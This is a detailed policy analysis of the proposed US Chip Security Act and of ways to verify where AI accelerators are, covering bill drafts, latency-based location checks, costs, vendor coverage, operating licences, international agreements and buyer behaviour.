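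The original bill also required the Commerce Department to study ways of checking what a chip was computing and of changing how illegally acquired chips work. In August 2025, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) proposed adding the bill to that year's defence legislation. This version omitted both topics and stated that the bill would not require a "kill switch" or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

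The reporting duty became stricter in March 2026 and then weaker. Under the 2025 texts, a licence holder had to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong, which gave it little reason to look. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical post by a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the committee's replacement, which required a report whenever a mechanism still failed, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. A chip that stopped responding would therefore have had to be reported. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) changed "includes a reporting requirement" to "may include" one.

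The timetable also became longer. Commerce would have two years to assess whether better mechanisms were needed and could then take another two to require them, so Rehman calculates that they might not be compulsory until about four years after the bill passes. Rehman also points out that Commerce would no longer have to require them at all. Huizenga said in a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), that the March text had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback.

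The June text gives the Commerce Secretary still more discretion. The Secretary would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress within 210 days. The eventual requirement would apply only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations, so a Secretary who disliked the bill could limit the requirement by recommending very little.

### Which chips the duty would cover

The duty applies when someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. If an American cloud company bought 10,000 accelerators and installed 8,000 in Ohio and 2,000 in Ireland, the bill would cover only the 2,000 in Ireland. It would apply again if the company transferred them to another firm in Ireland. Huizenga's June amendment confirms that its requirements do not apply to products in the United States.

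This leaves a gap, because a smuggler could buy chips from an American dealer and secretly ship them to China. The export would already be illegal, but the chips would never have needed a security mechanism because they were sold lawfully inside the United States. Even a vendor that put the mechanism in every chip could leave it switched off for American customers.

The bill would, however, require verification for exports to any foreign country, including exports that need no licence today, such as most sales to German data centres. The requirement also doesn't depend on a sale, so a company that sends in-house chips to its own foreign data centre would have to comply. Foundries would have to provide the mechanism only if they also designed the chip.

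Even for the chips it covers, the bill does not mandate a hardware mechanism. A company could comply by arranging periodic audits at the customer's site. An American company or its subsidiary could instead certify that all its chips were accounted for, if Commerce was satisfied that it kept secure control over their operation, repair and disposal. The June text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs "physical changes to hardware". The bill would become a firmware mandate only if Commerce required every covered chip to answer signals from a trusted server.

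The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers this flexibility an advantage, noting that audits would accommodate data centres with no connection to outside networks. Rehman objects that the text calls only for "periodic" audits. An operator that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first, so Rehman wants unannounced visits, as in nuclear inspections. Commerce could order unannounced visits under the present wording but would not have to.

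The June amendment would also let the Secretary of Commerce waive the whole requirement. The Secretary would first have to find that the mechanisms would unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that existing export powers cannot deal with competition from uncovered foreign chips. The Secretary would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance. The 2025 drafts required only seven days' notice, but they required the Secretary to try extending US controls to the foreign chips first.

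### Its place in the defence bill

The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. Its best chance is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

In July, *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, cited several sources as saying that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act. But a Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed on 14 July, mainly because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July.

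Support grew in November after press reports linked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised wording for the Chip Security Act and three other chip bills. The Republican House Speaker and the Democratic House leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

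In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. That estimate covers several bills, so the chance for this bill could be lower. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. The wording could still change, so the June amendment is only a guide to what might become law.

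### Finding a chip by timing its answer

The most technical method in the bill uses a "landmark", a trusted server at a known location. The server sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time taken sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). Suppose a chip should be in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away. That rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The chip is probably much closer than the limit, because signals move more slowly through cables and lose time in network equipment.

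A slow answer is harder to interpret. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres from the landmark, a range that includes parts of China. But it could also be in the right building on a congested network. A fast answer can therefore show that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one only gives investigators a reason to look. Placing more landmarks close to data centres makes fast answers more likely.

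The timing method has advantages over satellite navigation. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals often cannot get through data centre walls and are too easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the timing method does not reveal a chip's exact position or the data it is processing. This could make it more acceptable to customers worried about spying.

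The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared the main methods in September 2026. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* judged them on accuracy, security, ease of repetition and whether outsiders could verify the result. It preferred timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and considered this combination more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to send chips in for examination.

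CSET also recommended letting companies choose their own methods at first, and having BIS decide after a testing period whether to require particular ones. The bill broadly follows that sequence. CSET's other main recommendation was to make one organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be. Otherwise, if a distributor sells a chip to a cloud company that later resells it, each company may assume that another is keeping track. The June amendment would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of where chips should be and to demand the information for it.

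### The cost for each chip

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, valued 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. If a $1 million system covered 100,000 such chips, it would cost $10 per chip, or 0.04 per cent of the chip's price.

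The real cost could be much higher than the IAPS estimate. CSET expected location verification to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", which sounds less optimistic. But even at 50 times the IAPS estimate, the system would add $500 to a $25,000 chip, or 2 per cent. Cost alone would then be a weak reason for a vendor to leave the market.

Small vendors could still face a disadvantage, as small monitor makers do with the fixed fees for copy protection. If writing and maintaining the firmware cost each vendor $1 million, a company selling a million chips would pay $1 per chip, while a start-up selling 2,000 would pay $500 per chip. A shared network of landmarks would reduce the start-up's costs, but the start-up would still have to make its own chips respond to the signals.

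Inspecting a small site costs about as much as inspecting a large one, so the cost per chip is higher at small sites. If a visit cost $10,000, it would add $2 per chip at a site with 5,000 accelerators but $625 per chip at a site with 16. Inspections would also have to be repeated. CSET concluded that timed signals were more cost-effective than inspections, and would become more so as companies installed more chips.

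The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. BIS would need ten more employees, at an average of $240,000 a year. The estimate excludes what companies would spend on the mechanisms. The Congressional Budget Office reasoned that exporters of advanced AI chips already needed licences, so a new licence condition did not count as a new mandate. This reasoning looks weaker now that BIS has repealed its worldwide licensing rule, because verification would be a new expense for exporters that need no licence.

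### Whether it can be done

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Foster gave a different account in November, saying that Nvidia representatives who discussed the technical details with him had responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is unconfirmed. He said Nvidia had never put it in writing, and the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says Nvidia agrees that it can verify location through software, but the group is campaigning for the bill.

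The association's objection applies best to a requirement that every chip answer timed signals from a new worldwide network, and much less to the current bill, which also accepts audits and company certifications. Huizenga's June text limits the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, so Commerce could not demand a technique that did not yet exist. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, IAPS described several mechanisms it thought governments could put in place in about a year, which would match the bill's deadline.

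A stronger criticism is that a chip's location may reveal little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A correct location reading would be the same in both cases. BIS's November rule on remote access targets that problem, so location verification would have to work alongside such rules.

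Experts disagree about how well location verification would resist tampering. CSET thought its shortcomings had received too little attention, but still expected it to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Marketplace in *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that tracking might deter smugglers. In the same article, John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, warned that mandatory tracking could backfire as a way to preserve American leadership in AI. That risk would be greatest if foreign customers could buy comparable chips without tracking.

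### Nvidia's own condition of sale

On 30 November 2026, the week Huang was due to face questions from Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require location checks from some customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the requirement applies to some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI computing. That description seems to exclude ordinary businesses that buy their own servers, and perhaps large general cloud companies too.

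These providers must use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips they have and where the chips are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia also said it would visit customers' sites after delivery. The company introduced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America.

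Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is far fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled to China, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI counts in H100 equivalents, so a more powerful chip counts as more than one. The tool's use shows that some form of location reporting is practical with cooperative customers. It is weaker evidence about customers who want to hide their chips, and little evidence of whether other vendors could do the same with their chips.

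A dominant vendor can impose such a condition quickly. Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act for more than 18 months, and even if it passes this month, Commerce would have a year to impose a requirement. Customers who want Nvidia's newest chips also have a strong reason to accept its terms. For them, the condition is stricter than the bill in one respect, because the bill would let Commerce accept an audit or a certification instead of a software tool.

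But the condition binds only the customers Nvidia selects. A cloud company that objects to tracking can consider accelerators from AMD or another supplier instead. A rule for all exporters of covered chips would make that harder. It could also help Nvidia, which already has a tool in use, while some competitors might have to build one from scratch.

Nvidia also has a conflict of interest when it checks its own customers, since discovering a diversion could cost it sales. For this reason, CSET recommended that a third party certified by BIS run the servers. A Reuters report carried by The Standard suggested that Nvidia's announcement could ease some of the concerns behind the bill. If Congress dropped the bill as a result, it would be relying on a condition that Nvidia can change at any time. Commerce could also waive the bill's requirements, but only after giving Congress its reasons.

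## Which levers reach which AI chip vendors

Nvidia's new location checks bind only the cloud providers that Nvidia selects. To bind every AI chip vendor, a government would have to control something all the vendors need. Access to an advanced foundry comes closest, but Huawei can have its chips made in China.

### Who supplies the computing power

Five vendors shipped about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*. The unit measures a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

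| Vendor | Class | H100 equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Merchant | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | Mainly in-house | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | Merchant | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | In-house | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | Chinese | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The table leaves out start-ups such as Cerebras and SambaNova, and the in-house chips of Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI thinks that these vendors and Intel together probably account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI does track the Chinese maker Cambricon, which sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025. Each has roughly a quarter of the computing power of an H100, so the total was under 30,000 H100 equivalents.

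Google's output has grown quickly since then. Broadcom, which arranges production of Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Nvidia still leads. By mid-2026, its Blackwell chips alone provided about half the peak computing power of all AI chips sold to date, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's research.

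Huawei's output is harder to establish. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, but the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. For 2026, Epoch AI cites a press report that Huawei planned to double its output of the Ascend 910C. Doubling the report's 2025 figure of 300,000 gives 600,000 chips, while doubling Epoch AI's own 910C figure of 600,000 gives 1.2 million, or about 920,000 H100 equivalents. Huawei also sells the newer Ascend 950 family, so its total could be higher. But even 920,000 H100 equivalents would be less than half of what Broadcom shipped in TPUs in a single quarter.

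### The levers compared

The table below is about a rule that would require every vendor's chips to have a security feature, such as the ability to answer location checks. None of the laws in the table requires such a feature today.

| Lever | Law | Merchant vendors | In-house chips | Start-ups | Chinese makers at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; the Chip Security Act would add location checks for all exports | Partly: most sales to allies need no licence now | Partly: only chips sent to the owner's foreign data centres | Partly: no effect on one that sells only in the United States | No: the chips stay in China |
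| Foundry approval | The same 2018 Act, with a new BIS rule | Yes: they need TSMC or a similar foundry | Yes: the owner needs a foundry even if it sells nothing | Yes: without a foundry they have no product | No: Chinese foundries can supply them |
| Condition on US import or sale | New statute | Yes: the United States is the largest market | Yes, if the statute covers import and use as well as sale | Yes, including those with no exports | No: they sell few chips there |
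| EU product rules | Amended Cyber Resilience Act, or a new law | Yes, for chips supplied in the EU | No, unless the law also covers first use | Yes, if they sell in the EU | No: the law covers only chips supplied in the EU |
| Government purchasing | Existing procurement powers | Weakly: private customers buy far more | Weakly: through contracts for cloud services | Sometimes: one public order can matter | No: only China's government buys from them at home |
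| Large cloud buyers' specifications | Private contracts | Yes, if several big buyers insist | Only if the owner chooses | Yes: most need a few big customers | Only if Chinese buyers insist |

Even if BIS made the feature a condition of approving designers, the rule would not cover chips made, packaged and used within the United States. TSMC already makes some AI chips in Arizona, and as more packaging plants open there, more chips could be completed without being exported from Taiwan.

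A condition on the American market would close that gap if it also covered domestic production. The United States received about 78 per cent of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, up from 60 to 63 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024, according to Epoch AI estimates relayed by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. A vendor could hardly abandon that market to avoid a feature costing a few dollars a chip.

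### In-house chips at the border

Google can install a TPU in its own data centre in Ohio without selling it. But if a foundry in Taiwan made the chip, Google or a supplier has to import it. A ban on importing accelerators without the feature would therefore apply to Google, while a ban only on selling them might not.

The distinction between sold and unsold chips is also becoming less clear. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* reports that Google rents out TPUs through its cloud service and sells them, both to customers such as Anthropic for their own data centres and through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. It cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Google's TPU sales, measured by the power the chips need, will rise from 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026 to 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. A condition on sales would cover a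 growing share of TPUs, but not those Google keeps or rents out. It might not cover any of Meta's MTIA chips, of which Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands.

Section 302, the law behind the FCC's equipment rules, covers manufacture, import, sale, shipment and use, and drafters of an AI chip mandate could borrow its wording. Copying the FCC's exemptions would be riskier. The agency's import rules admit up to 4,000 units of a model for testing and product development. If a unit were an eight-chip server, that exemption would admit 32,000 accelerators. The ban on selling test units would offer little protection, because a company developing its own chips may not plan to sell them.

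### What the FCC can require of an AI server

The FCC's equipment authorization already applies to AI servers, because their digital circuits emit radio energy. But after the broadcast flag ruling, the FCC would struggle to use it to require location checks, which have even less to do with radio reception than the flag did. The FCC's power to exclude listed companies would not help either, because a rule against Huawei's chips would leave Nvidia, AMD and Google free to omit location checks.

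Congress would therefore have to pass a specific law, choose a suitable agency and fund the tests. A laboratory that measures radio emissions may have no experience attacking a chip's cryptographic keys. The Commerce Department already handles AI chip controls and would probably be a better choice, even if customs officers modeled their procedures on the FCC's.

### Chips made and used in China

None of the American or European levers in the table binds an Ascend chip that a Chinese foundry makes for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei needs no import permit from Washington, no EU declaration and no approval from TSMC. US controls on chipmaking equipment may limit how many Ascend chips Huawei can produce, but they don't give Huawei a reason to add a security feature to them.

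China's government could impose such a requirement, as it did with its own Wi-Fi security standard. Large Chinese customers could also ask for one. A single buyer, widely thought to be ByteDance, accounted for 79 per cent of Cambricon's revenue in 2024, according to Epoch AI. But neither Beijing nor ByteDance has an obvious reason to help the United States enforce its export controls. Any feature they did demand might send information only to Chinese authorities.

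Chips that Huawei exports are easier to regulate. If Malaysia barred imports of accelerators that could not respond to location checks, the rule would apply equally to Ascend and Nvidia chips. Malaysia would have to adopt such a rule itself and decide which authorities could see the results.

### What large buyers can demand

The five largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Governments, universities and all other companies shared the rest. A government can require a security feature in its purchasing terms without a new law, but those terms would influence the industry far more if the five companies adopted them too.

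These companies have already worked with chip designers on a shared security design called Caliptra. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, where cloud companies and their suppliers share hardware designs. Caliptra is a small security processor that a designer builds into a larger chip. Anyone can inspect the design and use it royalty-free.

When the larger chip powers on, Caliptra starts first, from code that nobody can change after manufacture. It checks the digital signature on its own firmware and records a fingerprint of the software that follows. It then uses a secret unique to the chip to create keys that prove the chip's identity and can sign a report of what software the chip loaded. A cloud company can use this process, called attestation, to check a machine before giving it work. The second version of Caliptra also supports signatures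 designed to withstand future quantum computers.

The four founders support Caliptra, and AMD has said it planned to start building it into its products in 2026. We cannot infer from their support how many accelerators in use already contain it. Amazon, which has its own security hardware called Nitro, was not a founder. Companies outside the group can still adopt Caliptra, and an open design would save start-ups some of the cost of developing their own.

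Caliptra's attestation could help with location checks by letting a trusted server verify that the right chip answered, but Caliptra does not determine a chip's location, count how much computing it does, or report to a government. Location checks would still need the servers and a reply fast enough to be useful. If signing the reply added 5 milliseconds, the chip's maximum possible distance from the server would grow by 750 kilometres unless the designers found a way to exclude that time.

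Researchers have proposed building further controls on such a design. Ansari describes one plan to use Caliptra, or another open design called OpenTitan, in a "guarantee processor" that would monitor all instructions and data entering or leaving an AI chip. Researchers have not yet published measurements of how much this would slow the chip.

Cloud companies have a commercial reason to want Caliptra, because it protects their machines from tampered firmware. They have less reason to demand location verification, which mainly helps governments catch smugglers. Even if all five insisted on it, Nvidia could sell a version without it to smaller buyers, and smugglers are more likely to get chips through those buyers than from Google. Google and Amazon also have their own chips, so antitrust authorities might object if the two companies joined other buyers in setting terms for competing vendors.

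### Licences to keep a processor running

In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said he wanted rules for tracking advanced chips and for stopping them from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. Of the two, the Act includes only tracking.

Foster's second idea would give a government influence over a chip long after its sale. A smuggled chip might work for a while, but it would stop when its permit expired.

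One detailed design, by the researcher Petrie, puts thousands of small security blocks inside the processor. Ansari explains that each block holds a public key in permanent memory and generates a random number. The licence issuer signs a permit with the matching private key, and the block checks the signature. The random number lets the block reject a reused permit. A valid permit adds to an allowance that falls as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block disables logic that the chip needs.

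Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Space on the chip is a minor problem, but developing and testing the mechanism would be much harder. Ansari found no functional prototypes of on-chip metering and cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, then 4 more years to deploy it widely enough. A simpler check in firmware could be ready sooner but would probably be easier to bypass.

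An operating licence would also create a new danger for honest owners. If the issuer made a mistake or lost its signing key, thousands of working chips could stop. A hostile government that controlled the issuer could stop them on purpose. A stolen signing key could do more harm than the leak of HDCP's master key did, because an attacker could issue licences to smuggled chips, and replacing a key stored in permanent memory would mean replacing the chip.

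The licence would not bind vendors either, because somebody would first have to use one of the levers in the table to make every designer include the mechanism.

### Agreements among chip-producing countries

A group of countries could jointly control the supplies that chip designers need. Belfield, whose work Ansari reviews, has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, accept inspections and get access to peaceful nuclear technology. A chip agreement could offer members advanced chips if they accepted security features and inspections. Another proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button" by Ramiah and colleagues, combines a chip register with offline licences and limits on how much computing a chip may do.

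*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include a register of where chips are, and six would track chip production, but only three include factory inspections. Three include firmware licences of the kind Foster's idea would need. This overlap is useful evidence of what researchers consider practical, although the proposals share some authors and sources.

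Production is a possible point of control because very few companies can make the essential parts. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators use. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Governments in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands could therefore bind merchant vendors, in-house designers and start-ups without having to find each chip at the border.

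Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it technically feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. But they deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and China is unlikely to halt its own factories at the request of countries that restrict its imports. An agreement without China could bind almost all the vendors in the first table but would leave Huawei free to expand. If China joined, inspectors would need access to factories and data centres that both sides consider sensitive.

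Finding every existing chip would also be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of about 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the facilities holding only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large, visible sites, so a government could find more. Satellite surveillance works well for sites above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but is less reliable for smaller ones. A treaty that relied on finding every existing chip would therefore become harder to enforce as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

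Ansari argues that time is running out to use control over manufacturing, because other producers may catch up while researchers are still developing the features. This is a good reason to settle inspection and reporting rules early, but not to mandate a mechanism before it is mature.

### How quickly older chips lose weight

A condition on new chips leaves the existing ones unchanged. If total computing power multiplies by a constant factor each year and nobody retires any chips, then:

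share of older chips = 1 ÷ (annual growth factor ^ years since the rule)

If total AI computing power doubles every year, older chips make up half of it after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. Recent growth has been faster, by a factor of about 3.3 a year from 2022, according to Epoch AI, and 2.6 in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

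| Annual growth in total computing power | Older chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2.6 times | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 3.3 times | 30% | 9% | 3% |

Growth could slow if companies run short of electricity, factories or money. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Old chips' share would fall a little faster than the table shows if owners retired them, though owners might instead sell them to less careful buyers.

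Older chips can remain numerous even as their share of the total falls. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If the total doubled each year, about 80 million H100 equivalents would lack the feature when a rule took effect at the start of 2028. Three years later, they would be only an eighth of the total but still four times the amount sold by the end of 2025, minus any that owners had retired. Someone who needs 10,000 chips for a secret project cares more about whether chips without the feature are for sale than about their share of the world's supply.

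Delay therefore matters even though the percentages in the table don't depend on the start date. If designers needed 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, annual doubling would multiply the stock of unmetered computing power by 2.8 to 16 before the first metered chip went on sale. Vendors could shorten the delay for features that work through firmware by updating some older chips.

Exempt vendors also keep adding chips without the feature. If total computing power doubles each year and exempt vendors supply 10 per cent of the new computing power, about 21 per cent of the total would lack the feature after three years, with 12.5 per cent coming from older chips and 8.75 per cent from new ones. That share would keep falling towards 10 per cent but never below it, so closing the exemptions eventually matters more than waiting for old chips to wear out.

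### Whether buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers

Critics of hardware mandates argue that foreign buyers will choose Chinese chips if American ones come with tracking. This concern is reasonable where buyers distrust the US government. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. But China also wants to promote its own chipmakers, so its objection may not show how an Indonesian or Emirati company would behave.

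Huawei is looking for such customers. Bloomberg's *Huawei set to unveil new AI chips as it challenges Nvidia* reports that Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt and leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Huawei also plans to link up to 100,000 chips in one cluster, which would partly make up for each chip's lower speed.

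Bloomberg reports that Huawei currently lacks the production capacity to meet demand, and that it recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent because components were scarce. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips. A foreign buyer trying to avoid a location check might have to wait behind Chinese customers and pay more for a slower chip. Location verification would probably add no more than about 2 per cent to the price of an American chip.

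Chinese developers have more political encouragement to use Ascend than foreign companies do, yet Bloomberg found that leading ones such as DeepSeek still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and used domestic chips more for running them. Smugglers also still bring Nvidia's best chips into China. Many buyers evidently value those chips enough to accept legal risk, so a modest location check is unlikely to drive most of them away from Nvidia.

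Most of the market has even less reason to switch from Nvidia to Huawei. The United States received 78 per cent of new computing power in early 2026, and buyers there are not going to switch. The remaining 22 per cent includes China, where US restrictions already limit sales of American chips. The contested customers are therefore a minority, though they include countries that Washington and Beijing both want as partners.

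The objection grows stronger as the feature becomes more intrusive. A data centre operator in Malaysia might tolerate a server that checks which country its chips are in, but refuse to depend on a foreign agency for permission to switch them on. The objection will also grow stronger if Huawei's production increases enough to supply the rest of the world. The United States' November 2026 export rule has already made American chips harder to buy in five countries, including Malaysia. If buyers there turn to Huawei over the next year, it will be difficult to tell whether the licence requirement, a location check or a shortage was the cause.
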